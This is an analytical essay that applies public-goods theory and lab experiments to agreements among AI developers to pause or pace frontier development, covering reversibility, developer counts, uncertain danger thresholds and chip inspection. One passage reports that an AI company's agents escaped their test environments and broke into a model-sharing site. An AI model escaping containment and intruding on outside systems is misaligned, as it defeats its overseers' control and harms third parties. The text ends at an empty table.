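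Adding one token to a stock of *S* tokens raises each person's benefit by about 2/√*S* per period. If the token stays in the stock permanently, the discounted total is four times as much, or 8/√*S* for each person and 24/√*S* for all three. A token costs 1, so the group gains from adding tokens until 24/√*S* falls to 1, at a stock of 576. Someone who counts only their own benefit stops when 8/√*S* falls to 1, at a stock of 64, which is ordinary free riding.

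Now each member can also withdraw up to a third of the stock. If everyone expects the group to return the stock to its usual level in the next period, whatever anyone adds today, an extra token brings its giver 2/√*S* only once. Each of the three members then withdraws a third of that token in the next period, so the giver recovers a third of a token, worth 0.25 today. Adding a token is worthwhile only while 2/√*S* + 0.25 is at least 1, so the stock stops growing at about 7.

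Different expectations lead to different outcomes, because a contribution is worth more if people expect the others to leave a larger stock alone, or even to add to it. In this example, any long-run stock from 7 to 64 can sustain itself when withdrawals are allowed, but only 64 can when they aren't. *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2014) proves the general result that, as wear and tear shrinks towards zero, the possible long-run levels of an irreversible good converge on a single point, while a reversible good still has a range of inefficient ones.

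A ban on withdrawals matters even though nobody withdraws anything once the stock has settled. *The Free Rider Problem* (2012), an earlier version of the theory by Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, explains why. With a ban, each person knows that if the stock rose above the level the others wanted, the others could not pull it back down. That makes it safer to contribute when the stock is just below that level, which in turn makes it safer to contribute when the stock is a little lower, and so on back to the start.

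Patience helps only at one end of the range. The table applies the 2012 formulas to the same three people with withdrawals allowed. It assumes that 5 percent of the stock wears out each period and that the group has enough income to maintain the efficient stock.

| Discount factor | Lowest long-run stock | Highest long-run stock | Efficient stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 7 | 58 | 436 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 923 | 3,787 |
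| 0.99 | 8 | 5,696 | 10,169 |
| 0.999 | 9 | 12,840 | 13,868 |

The highest stock rises from 13 percent of the efficient level to 93 percent, while the lowest barely changes. So very patient people can come close to the efficient level even when contributions are reversible, but they can also stay near the lowest stock, depending on what they expect of one another. In this theory, irreversibility removes the bad outcomes when the good wears out slowly, but it does not make a better outcome available.

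### A theory without punishment

These results cover only Markov equilibria, in which people's choices depend only on the present stock. If the stock is 50, a member acts the same way whether everyone has been contributing or one member has just taken from it, so nobody punishes past conduct.

Battaglini and colleagues defend this assumption for problems such as pollution, where large numbers of people act independently and anonymously. The defence is weaker for frontier AI, where a few developers know one another and watch each other closely. The assumption also rules out the strategy that sustained restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, in which the other developers respond to a breakout by resuming development.

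With punishment, the comparison reverses, and groups can do better when contributions are reversible. In one strategy that Battaglini and colleagues examine, everybody builds the stock up to 576, and after any deviation it falls to 7 permanently. This threat works for three people if the discount factor is above 0.80, and for five if it is above 0.86. Even at 0.75, a similar threat lets three people sustain a stock of 520. If contributions are irreversible, people who are less than perfectly patient cannot sustain the efficient path. The others can stop adding to the stock after a deviation, but they cannot remove what is already there, so the deviator keeps benefiting from it.

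The theory therefore predicts that irreversible contributions produce more of the good among people who look only at the stock, but that reversible ones allow more of it among patient people who respond to each other's conduct and settle on the best equilibrium available to them.

### Cooperation in small steps

A player who can't take back a contribution can't punish others by withdrawing it. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) model this with two players who each choose a level of cooperation in every period and can never lower it. As in a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains from the other's cooperation and loses from its own.

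In one of their examples, a player's payoff each period is the other's level minus half the square of its own. Both would do best at level 1, where each gets 0.5 a period, but neither can safely go straight there. If one player jumps to 1 while the other stays at 0, the second collects 1 every period from then on, and the first can't respond by lowering its level. A player can only withhold further increases. Some increase must therefore always remain to be withheld, so cooperation keeps rising but never reaches level 1.

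With a discount factor of 0.8, the best path the two players can sustain starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5 and then 0.56, is at 0.69 in the tenth period, and approaches 0.8 without reaching it. For a player already at 0.8, a small increase lowers its own payoff by 0.8 per unit. The other player's next increase is worth 1 per unit but comes a period later, so it counts for only 0.8. The limit is 0.8 because above that level, a player loses more from an increase than it gains from the other's response.

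If the players could lower their levels freely, they could both start at 1. A player that cheated would gain 1 for one period and then nothing, because the other would drop to 0. A player that kept cooperating would get 0.5 every period, worth 2.5 in total. This is the same as the monthly condition, with a response time of one period.

The loss from moving gradually can be small. The limit in this example equals the discount factor, so very patient players come close to full cooperation. Lockwood and Thomas show that shorter periods have the same effect. Players lose little by being unable to step back if they can take small steps often and see each other's steps quickly.

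The loss can be permanent if most of the benefit comes at the end. Suppose each unit of a player's own cooperation lowers its payoff by 0.5, and each unit of the other's raises it by 1, except that the total benefit jumps to 2 when the other reaches the full level of 1. If both reached the full level, each would get 1.5 per period. However patient they are, they never reach it, and their average payoffs approach only 0.5. Neither would have anything left to withhold after the last step, so each would rather stop short and let the other finish. The footbridge avoids this problem because a resident who withholds the last payment loses the bridge, whereas a player in this example benefits only from what the other does. A developer that considers its own project safe and its rival's dangerous would be more like a player in this example than like a resident.

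Lockwood and Thomas also let each player cut its cooperation by a small percentage per period. This makes cheating more profitable, because a player who cheats can reduce its cooperation instead of just not increasing it. It also makes punishment harsher, because the other player can cut back in response. They find that the harsher punishment matters more, so a little reversibility supports more cooperation than none. When benefits and costs rise linearly up to full cooperation, any amount of reversibility supports more cooperation than none.

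### The temptation and the means of deterring it

Reversibility therefore tempts developers to break out, but it also lets the others deter a breakout by threatening to resume too. If developers keep their chips and research teams intact, any of them can resume quickly, and the others can respond just as quickly. Scrapping the chips slows both the breakout and the response. Lockwood and Thomas mention disarmament as a similar case, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed.

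The power to retaliate is worth keeping if members would notice a breakout soon enough to do something about it. In the gradualism example they would, because both players see every move after one period, and a cheat gains nothing lasting in the meantime. If members could detect a breakout only after it had succeeded, the power to retaliate would help little, and they would be safer giving up the means of breaking out.

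The models also leave out two features of AI that strengthen the temptation. First, developers cannot unlearn how to build a dangerous system, and a completed breakout may leave nobody able to restore the agreement. In the models, a group can recover from withdrawals because tokens taken out of the stock can go back in the next period. Second, a single developer's breakout could use up everyone's safety, while each person in the three-person example can remove at most a third of the stock.

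The two proposals described earlier mix reversible and irreversible commitments. Stopping a training run is easy to reverse. Moving chips into a monitored data centre is somewhat harder to reverse, because the owner would have to expel the monitors first, and destroying chips is harder still. The Scher draft would require a withdrawing state to give up its large chip clusters. If this rule worked, it would reduce the temptation to leave without weakening the remaining states' ability to respond, since they would keep their own clusters. But it works only if the state leaves openly and obeys the rule. Plan A's requirement that computing power be destructible depends less on the departing state's obedience, at least where the other side controls the kill switch.

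A member's own successors can also take back its contribution. *Irreversibility, Complementarity, and the Dynamics of Public Good Provision* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) models two parties that value a public good differently and alternate in government at random. The party in power decides how much of the good to provide and how much to invest in technology that makes it cheaper to provide later. If the parties differ little, a successor's ability to undo the investment makes no difference in the long run. If they differ sharply, making the investment irreversible leads the party that values the good more to invest more, and both parties then provide more of the good, without anyone having to be punished. The nearest equivalent for AI might be spending on inspection technology, which would make restraint easier for later governments, including ones that care less about the danger.

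### What students did with a shared stock

Since the theory supports either answer, Battaglini and colleagues tested it on 129 students at the California Institute of Technology and Columbia University. The students played the token game in groups of three, with 20 tokens each per period, or groups of five, with 16 each. In five of the ten sessions they could withdraw up to their share of the stock, and in the other five they could only add to it. After each period, a die roll gave the game a one in four chance of ending, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.75. Each student played ten games, changing groups between games, and no game lasted more than 17 periods.

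The table compares the median stock in periods 9 to 11 with the stock predicted for period 10 without punishment and with the most the group could have accumulated by period 10 on the efficient path.

| Group | Predicted without punishment | Observed | Efficient path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, withdrawals allowed | 7 | 16 | 576 |
| Five, withdrawals allowed | 6 | 26 | 800 |
| Three, no withdrawals | 44 | 306 | 576 |
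| Five, no withdrawals | 42 | 350 | 800 |

Groups did far better when nobody could take anything out. Groups that could make withdrawals ended with about 2 percent of the efficient long-run stock. That is worse than in ordinary public-goods experiments, where nothing carries over between rounds and contributions typically fall to 10 to 20 percent of the best level after ten rounds.

Almost all groups began generously. In groups of three that allowed withdrawals, the median stock reached about 40 in the second period, compared with a prediction of 7. It then halved in a single period and fell to 11 by the fifth. Withdrawals made up 28 percent of all decisions in these groups and 36 percent in the groups of five. Groups that could not withdraw were also generous at first, but they kept their early contributions and continued adding to them, which is largely why they ended so far above the prediction.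 If developers were most willing to restrain themselves just after a frightening incident, this would be a reason to ask them then for steps they could not easily undo.

In the groups of three that allowed withdrawals, threats of punishment could have sustained a stock of 520, but the students' stocks stayed far below that. Students responded to each other, giving more after a period in which the others had given more and less after one in which contributions had been very unequal. But they could punish a free rider only by giving less or taking more out, which hurt the cooperative members just as much. Stocks in these groups were no higher in the last five games than in the first five, whereas stocks in groups without withdrawals rose with experience.

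Battaglini and colleagues tested how much the prospect of punishment mattered by running a one-period version of the game. Its payoffs included the predicted future value of the stock, so anyone who looked only at the stock had the same incentives as in the long game, but players had no later period in which to punish each other. At middling stocks, the 54 students in this version contributed about as much as players in the long game. In groups of three, contributions were higher in the long game when the stock was zero or at least 25. Threats and rewards thus seem to have played a small part.

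In the games without withdrawals, Battaglini and colleagues classed 79 percent of the students as conditional cooperators, who give more when others do. In the games with withdrawals, they classed 27 percent that way, and they say they have no good explanation for the gap. Students may find it harder to reciprocate when they expect others to withdraw what has been contributed.

The late figures come from few groups, because the die ended most games early. Among the groups of three in which players could withdraw contributions, only eleven reached period 9 and three reached period 10. But the difference between the conditions is large and statistically significant in each of the first ten periods, so it doesn't depend on those few groups.

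The number of choices may also help explain why students in the token game didn't use punishment. Battaglini and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Vespa on a shared resource, which suggests that players may cooperate through threats when they have two possible actions, but fail to with three. The students had dozens of possible actions. If the same is true of developers, threatening retaliation would enforce a complete halt more easily than a limit on pace, because everyone could tell what counts as a violation.

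### Success from one round to the next

The token game had no provision point, and Battaglini and colleagues say they left out a bonus for reaching a set level. Experiments with thresholds usually lack the carryover that the token game has, because groups buy a new good each round.

Contributions in those experiments do not always fall toward zero with repetition. Cadsby and Maynes found that with a high enough reward, contributions converged on the provision point over the rounds. A high provision point discouraged groups from supplying the good only when there was no refund. Groups also did better when members could give any amount than when they had to give everything or nothing. This is in tension with the lesson from Vespa's experiment. Flexible contributions help a group divide the burden, but they may make it harder to tell who has broken an agreement.

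Contributions that settle near the provision point can still often miss it, as they did in the refund groups described earlier. Those groups could try again in the next round, but an agreement to prevent a breakout has to succeed every month. If its chance of success were 95 percent each month, independent of the other months, its chance of lasting thirty months would be only 21 percent. At 99 percent a month, it would be 74 percent.

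A threshold does not guarantee coordination, even in a single round. In theory, a minimum size for a project should help by adding better equilibria to a game in which free riding would otherwise prevail. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, tested this in a one-round experiment. Coordination often failed, and thresholds imposed by the experimenters were at best ineffective and often made matters worse. The students had no earlier rounds to learn from, so the result is more relevant to the start of an agreement than to its later months.

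### Preventing and maintaining

People who fund a footbridge create something new, while developers that abstain from dangerous AI development prevent something bad. In *Public Good Provision and Public Bad Prevention* (1998), Joep Sonnemans, Arthur Schram and Theo Offerman examined this difference by giving students two versions of a threshold game with equivalent payoffs, one in which contributions provided a good and one in which they prevented a bad. The students cooperated more when providing a good.

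Simon Gächter, Felix Kölle and Simone Quercia compared creating a good with preserving one in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons* (2017). Some people cooperated by contributing to a common pool, while others started with a full pool and cooperated by not taking from it. The incentives were identical, but the second group cooperated less. They were less inclined to match others' cooperation, though more inclined to punish those who took too much.

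Restraint is on the less favourable side of both comparisons, so it is probably somewhat harder than the fundraising experiments suggest. The greater readiness to punish is more encouraging, since deterrence depends on members who will respond to a breakout even if they lose something by doing so.

### From students to developers

The students in the token game earned between $20 and $50 each. A government or an AI company has far more at stake, employs people to think through its strategy, and can spend months negotiating. The groups of three and five were about the right size, though, unlike the groups in much of the theory of free riding.

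Several features of the experiment made cooperation harder than it might be for developers. The students were not allowed to talk, so they could not agree on a target or warn each other about the consequences of a withdrawal. They could not single out a free rider, whereas states can impose sanctions on one country or cut off its supply of chips. They also had only an hour or two to find a strategy that Battaglini and colleagues established with a mathematical proof.

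Other features made the group's task easier. At the end of every period, everyone saw exactly what each member had added or withdrawn, which no inspection system for AI could match. All members had the same income and valued the stock equally. Nobody could win the game outright by withdrawing first, and a group that ran down its stock could rebuild it.

The amounts in these experiments, such as the median stock of 16 out of 576, are therefore a poor guide to how an agreement between Washington and Beijing would fare. The difference between the two conditions is better evidence. Different students took part in each, but the group sizes, incomes and ban on talking were the same, and the only rule that differed was the right to withdraw. The comparison suggests that the possibility of retaliation does not produce cooperation by itself, even in a small group whose members can see everything.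 Developers would probably have to agree beforehand on what counts as a breach and how the others will respond, which the students had no way to do.

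## How many developers must abstain, and how the number grows

Each group in the token game had a fixed size of three or five members. Residents who fund a footbridge know how many they are and how much they have to raise. Members of a restraint agreement don't know how many developers there are or how many must abstain. The number who must abstain depends on what makes AI dangerous, and it grows as dangerous systems become cheaper to build.

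### What kind of good restraint is

The economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods by whose efforts supply them. His *Why Cooperate?* (2010) has chapters on single best efforts, weakest links, aggregate efforts and mutual restraint. His chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) explains how global public goods work.

One country can supply a single-best-effort good for everyone. American research meant for Americans produced two polio vaccines that the whole world now uses. A weakest-link good depends on the country that does least, so a disease survives until every country has eliminated it. An aggregate-effort good depends only on the total, so a cut in greenhouse gases does as much good in one country as in another. Mutual restraint, in the words of Barrett's chapter title, means "agreeing what states ought not to do". It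 is often a prisoner's dilemma in which, for example, each country would like all the others to ban a chemical while it stays free to use some.

Restraint from dangerous AI development is a case of mutual restraint, but that doesn't settle how many developers have to take part. If the first superintelligence determines the outcome for everyone, restraint is also a weakest-link good, because a single developer that breaks it ends everyone's safety. If the danger comes from accidents and misuse at many laboratories, restraint is closer to an aggregate effort, because each developer that stops removes part of the danger. Some of the supporting work is a single best effort. For example, one country could invent a reliable way to check what a data centre is computing and give it to all the others.

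Smallpox eradication shows how well a weakest-link effort can go. International aid for the programme came to about $100 million, and the world has saved roughly $1.35 billion a year since, in 1967 dollars. Barrett points out that once every other country is free of a disease, the last one may have a strong reason to eliminate it too, because it can then stop vaccinating. With AI, the last developer still at work may instead have a reason to continue, because it has the lead to itself.

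Barrett also argues that small groups find such goods easier to supply because their threats are more believable. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes, either can respond to a breach by polluting again, and would be better off doing so. In a large group, members that resume polluting to punish one defector give up much of what the rest have achieved, so the defector can expect them to keep complying. This problem is specific to aggregate efforts. When a single breakout is enough to make everyone unsafe, the other developers lose little more by resuming after one. Developers can therefore threaten defectors more credibly under an agreement against a weakest-link danger, which needs all of them to abstain, than under one against an aggregate danger, which can do without some.

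### The smallest group that gains

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied choices in which people either join in or stay out. In the case closest to AI restraint, everyone is better off the more people join, but each person does best by staying out. Schelling used *k* for the number of people who have to join before those who do are better off than if nobody had, even though the outsiders do better still.

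Suppose there are eight developers. Each one that abstains loses 3 a month in income and makes all eight safer, which is worth 1 a month to each of them.

| Developers abstaining | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | (none left) |

Here *k* is 4, so four developers gain by abstaining even if the other four never do. They still need an enforceable contract, because any one of them would save 3 by leaving and lose only 1. If safety requires all eight to abstain, *k* is 8 and no smaller group gains anything.

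Schelling noticed that a committed group can also be too large to attract the remaining developers. If four of the eight developers have committed, the other four get 4 each by staying out and would get 5 each if they all joined. If six have committed, the last two get 6 each by staying out and only 5 by joining, so they have no reason to join. The six could threaten to disband unless the others joined, but then their commitment would have to be conditional.

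Governments can change the game by deciding for several developers at once. Suppose two governments each control four of the eight developers. By holding back all four of its developers, a government gains 1 for each of them, whatever the other government does. Both governments therefore abstain, although each developer would have raced if left to itself. Schelling shows that two equal blocs can also face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on the payoffs. For example, if all eight must abstain and a breakout brings no prize, the governments are in an assurance game. Governments' ability to change the game is a good reason to place the obligations on states, as the Scher draft and Plan A both do.

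The effect of newcomers on *k* depends on the group's goal. If shipowners want a lighthouse, *k* is the number needed to share its cost, and it stays the same however many others use the light. But if whalers want to protect whales and enough outsiders hunt freely, no number of restrained whalers can make restraint worthwhile.

Schelling's harbour example is the most useful for AI. A harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once, and some owners agree to sail only a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 must take part, which puts 30 of their vessels in the harbour at a time, plus the 10 belonging to owners who didn't join. With 120 owners, all 120 must take part. Adding 20 owners raises the number required by 30, and adding one more would make the scheme fail even if everybody joined.

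If members stayed in port altogether, 60 out of 100 owners would be enough, or 80 out of 120, so each newcomer would add only one to the number required. A halt in AI development resembles that stricter scheme, while a limit on pace resembles sailing a third of the time. Members that keep developing slowly use up some of the safe room themselves, so a limit on pace leaves less for outsiders. If even a single dangerous project is too many, there is no safe room, and every developer has to halt under either scheme.

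### A pause by the leading companies alone

Many American officials would say that the *k* developers who must abstain have to include Chinese ones. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress (2026) quotes the remark but urges the government to discuss pacing with Beijing anyway.

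The number *k* may be smaller if the AI Futures Project is right that limiting American companies would slow China too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with American companies and extending the limits to other countries later. Under this proposal, Chinese companies would have weaker American models whose output they could train on, and worse algorithms and models to steal.

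Their simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. A milder option would reserve, for instance, 70 percent of it for customers and 25 percent for safety work whose code and results the company must publish, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. A third option would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

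All of these options leave existing models in use, so a follower could go on copying them until it caught up. Beyond that point, its progress would depend on how fast it can advance by itself. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind and has been keeping pace with the leaders. If it would move at half speed with nothing to copy, it would need twelve months to close the gap after the leaders paused. At a quarter of its present speed it would need two years, and at four-fifths it would need seven and a half months. Copying the paused models would shorten all of these times.

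tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make the same distinction. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, based on domestic chips, talent and data, and ones derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. For anyone considering a pause, the present gap matters less than what the gap would become if American companies slowed down.

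Chinese companies have their own research strengths. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how export controls and scarce capital have pushed them towards algorithms and engineering that get more out of limited hardware. A pause in America would not stop this work, which lets even more developers catch up.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) gives a different reason for confidence. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the company's advantage could make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. American companies could therefore cap the computing power they use for research, keep selling their models, and still match China's speed.

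An American cap set to match China's speed makes slowing down acceptable to a country that mainly fears losing its lead. It does less for a country that fears superintelligence itself, because the cap has to rise whenever China speeds up. American companies alone are therefore enough to make the race slower and more careful, but not to stop it.

Parrack also wants American companies to use the time to protect their models from theft and distillation, without which the lead could disappear suddenly. This advice is in tension with the AI Futures Project's argument, because as American companies guard their work better, Chinese companies depend on it less, so a pause in America slows them less. Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (Why are American large models ahead again?), reports that American companies are already trying to limit the spread of their capabilities, which pushes followers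 to rely on their own models, data and training methods. A pause would slow followers most while they still copy a great deal, but it would be safest for the leader once they no longer can.

### Each developer as a point of failure

Extra contributors to a provision-point good can make up for those who refuse. The ten residents can pay for their footbridge even if four of them refuse. With twenty residents, fourteen could refuse and the other six could still pay without giving more than the bridge is worth to them. People may be more tempted to free ride in a larger group, but the group has more ways to reach the total.

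When everyone must abstain, extra developers have the opposite effect. Suppose each of *n* members has a chance *p* of lapsing in any month, meaning that it resumes development for whatever reason, and that members lapse independently of one another. Restraint survives *T* months with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿᵀ.

If each member has a 0.5 percent chance of defecting each month, the probability that none defects in 24 months is 79 percent for two members and 43 percent for seven. The table gives other cases over the same period.

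| Members | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 79% | 62% |
| 3 | 93% | 70% | 48% |
| 7 | 85% | 43% | 18% |
| 15 | 70% | 16% | 3% |

For seven members to be as safe as two at 0.5 percent, each would need a monthly chance of only about 0.14 percent.

The same arithmetic affects rules that allow some risk. The most ambitious option from Lifland and colleagues is a ceiling on risk, for example less than 1 percent existential risk a month, as estimated by outside assessors. One company at that ceiling would have an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If the ceiling applied to each company separately, the chance that at least one of three companies at the ceiling would cause a catastrophe within a year would be 30 percent, assuming their risks were independent. To limit the total risk, a government has to lower each company's ceiling whenever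 another company enters.

Restraint is less likely to last when more developers are able to do the dangerous work, whether or not they sign an agreement. Adding a capable developer to the agreement therefore helps, as long as membership makes it less likely to do that work. Suppose two members each have a 0.5 percent monthly chance of lapsing, and a third capable developer stays outside, with a 5 percent monthly chance of starting a dangerous project. The probability that restraint lasts 24 months is only 23 percent. If the outsider joins and becomes as reliable as the others, the probability rises to 70 percent.

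Independence is also a strong assumption. If a single event, such as a war, would make all the members lapse together, the number of members matters less. In the extreme case where they all lapse together or not at all, a 0.5 percent monthly chance of a lapse leaves an 89 percent chance that restraint holds for 24 months, whatever the size of the group. Members that distrust one another could do worse than the table suggests, since each new member gives the rest another reason for suspicion. A lapse need not lead to catastrophe if the other members catch it in time, so the table shows only the chance that every member keeps abstaining.

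### A threshold that falls

The number of capable developers depends partly on how much computation a dangerous system takes. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. Scher and colleagues cite a lower estimate for their draft treaty, closer to threefold a year, at which the capability would still need about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

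By the draft's figures, a developer would need about 12,800 H100 chips, costing $400 million, to perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. After two years of sixfold annual gains, it would need about 360, costing $11 million. A handful of companies and governments can spend $400 million on chips for one project, but a great many can spend $11 million.

The table shows how much it would help to slow progress. Its last column gives the time until the same capability fits under the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations for a new model.

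| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after two years | Chips for a three-month run | Years until it fits under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $11 million | 2.6 |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $44 million | 4.2 |
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | $100 million | 6.6 |
| 1.5-fold | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | $178 million | 11.4 |

These costs exclude staff and electricity and are calculated at 2025 chip prices. Cheaper chips would lower the costs further.

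Restraint on research could slow efficiency gains and so move the world down this table, but nobody has measured how far. The limits on training would slow research somewhat, because researchers often have to test a new method on a large model to know whether it works. The draft's ban on efficiency research would presumably slow it more. Some gains would continue as developers adopted methods that others had already discovered and countries outside the agreement kept working, and small teams might carry on in secret. If efficiency still doubled every year, the capability would take 6.6 years to fit under the limit instead of 2.6. Four extra years are valuable to an agreement meant to last five or ten, but an agreement with no end date would still have to keep lowering its limits.

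Openly released models also lower the barrier to entry. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) describes as probably the most capable Chinese model and the best one with open weights. Moonshot posted the weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download. A developer that starts from such a model avoids most of the cost of the original training run. The Scher draft accounts for this with a stricter limit on further training of existing models.

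The number of capable developers today is uncertain. In the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that Qi discusses, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for essentially all of the top ten models. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth, with a score of 47 against the leader's 65. But it ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis revised its tests in late October to add harder reasoning and more real engineering and scientific work. Three companies seem to be at the frontier by the new tests, and at least one more by the old ones. The number that must abstain depends on which abilities would make a system dangerous, which can't be determined from a ranking alone.

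An agreement becomes more fragile as the number of capable developers grows. Suppose there are three at the start and another every two months, and each joins the agreement as soon as it becomes capable. Each member has a 0.5 percent chance of lapsing in any month. By the end of two years there are fourteen members, and the chance that at least one lapses in a given month has risen from 1.5 percent to almost 7 percent, although no member has become less reliable. The chance of going all 24 months without a lapse is 36 percent, compared with 70 percent if the number had stayed at three.

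### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Members also have to decide how much restraint is enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when a group doesn't know how much is enough. They had 400 students in Germany play a game in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, with the first ten costing €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each person in the group. If the group contributed too few chips, everybody in it lost a large sum. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

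In one version, all ten students in a group knew that the group needed 150 chips and that each of them would lose €15 if it fell short. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost a student €6. If the others gave their shares, a student who gave only the ten cheap chips would save €5 but cause everyone, including that student, to lose €15. Each student was therefore pivotal, as in the footbridge example. Eight of the ten groups reached the threshold. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached it.

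In the other versions, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel picked it after the students had contributed. Out of 20 groups, 16 gave so little that catastrophe was certain. The other four still faced at least an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, and it happened to all of them. With the loss fixed at €15, groups that knew the threshold gave 151 chips on average, and groups that didn't gave 77. The groups that didn't know had proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips, and had pledged more, at almost 16 chips per person. Most of these students then gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 percent of those who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged.

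The reason lies in what one more expensive chip achieves. When the threshold may be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, an extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the student who pays for it, plus the ordinary €0.05, so it returns €0.20 for €1. The ten students together gain €2, and they would do best to contribute all 200, but no individual has a reason to. More generally, if *R* is the width of the range, a student gains from paying for a needed chip only if

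15/*R* + 0.05 ≥ 1,

which means that *R* can be at most 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether behaviour changes at that line. They compared five versions of the game, each played by ten groups of ten students.

| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
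|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145-to-155 version each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the 140-to-160 version, where the range was only ten chips wider, catastrophe happened every time. Learning more about a threshold may therefore help very little until the remaining uncertainty is small, and then help a great deal. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual harm.

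The danger point in AI capability is more uncertain than any of these. The students knew the exact range and that every value in it was equally likely. AI developers have no agreed range and no agreed scale for one, since the relationship between computation and capability changes over time, and a change of tests can move a model from fourth place to twelfth. Accidents don't narrow the range much. Parrack recounts that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The incident showed that present systems can do harm, but not how much more development it would take to cause a catastrophe.

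Developers may be better placed than the students in one respect, because a group can tolerate a wider range when it stands to lose more. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been about 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would have been narrow enough in theory. A developer that expects a catastrophe to destroy everything it values might therefore stop well short of the earliest possible danger point, without knowing where the true one is. This depends on how heavily the developer weighs catastrophe against the gains from one more step.

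Negotiators could also set a specific limit themselves, such as 10²⁴ operations, which would make breaches easier to recognise. But the students kept to 150 chips because falling short brought a loss that nobody could waive. A developer that exceeds a treaty limit by a tenth probably suffers no catastrophe, and it knows this. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when nature's threat is too vague to deter anyone, an agreement has to include its own threat, and they cite the trade restrictions that protected the ozone layer. The nearest equivalent in the Scher draft is the loss of access to AI chips, which would hurt a country wherever the real danger point turned out to be.

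## Detecting a breach in time to answer it

The threat of losing access to AI chips deters a country only if the other members would discover a breach early enough to act on it. Unlike a footbridge fund, which has to be counted only once, a restraint agreement requires new evidence every month, because a country that passes inspection in March could breach the agreement in April.

The response window is the time the other parties have to answer a breach. It runs from the start of a breakout to the point where they can no longer undo its gains. Restraint therefore depends on what inspectors can see and how long the window lasts.

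### Chips and the buildings that hold them

Most proposals for inspection start with chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals by the job they do: bringing new chips into monitored sites, making sure the chips there do only permitted work, and finding the chips that already exist elsewhere.

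New chips are fairly easy to track at present. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to the data centre, and governments could halt production if the tracking failed. At known sites, inspectors could combine cameras, power measurements and checks on network traffic. If they still had doubts, they could switch the site off and confirm that it stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether these measures would work, and a government might refuse even effective ones.

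Detection is weakest for chips at undeclared sites. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which concentrates on large sites, covers only 15 percent of the chips.

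Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from one open study, in which an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four smaller ones. The table compares a site's chance of detection with the time it would need to reach 10²⁴ operations, the Scher draft's limit for training a new model. The times follow from the draft's figures for chip speed.

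| Size of site (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Prospects of detection without concealment |
|---|---|---|
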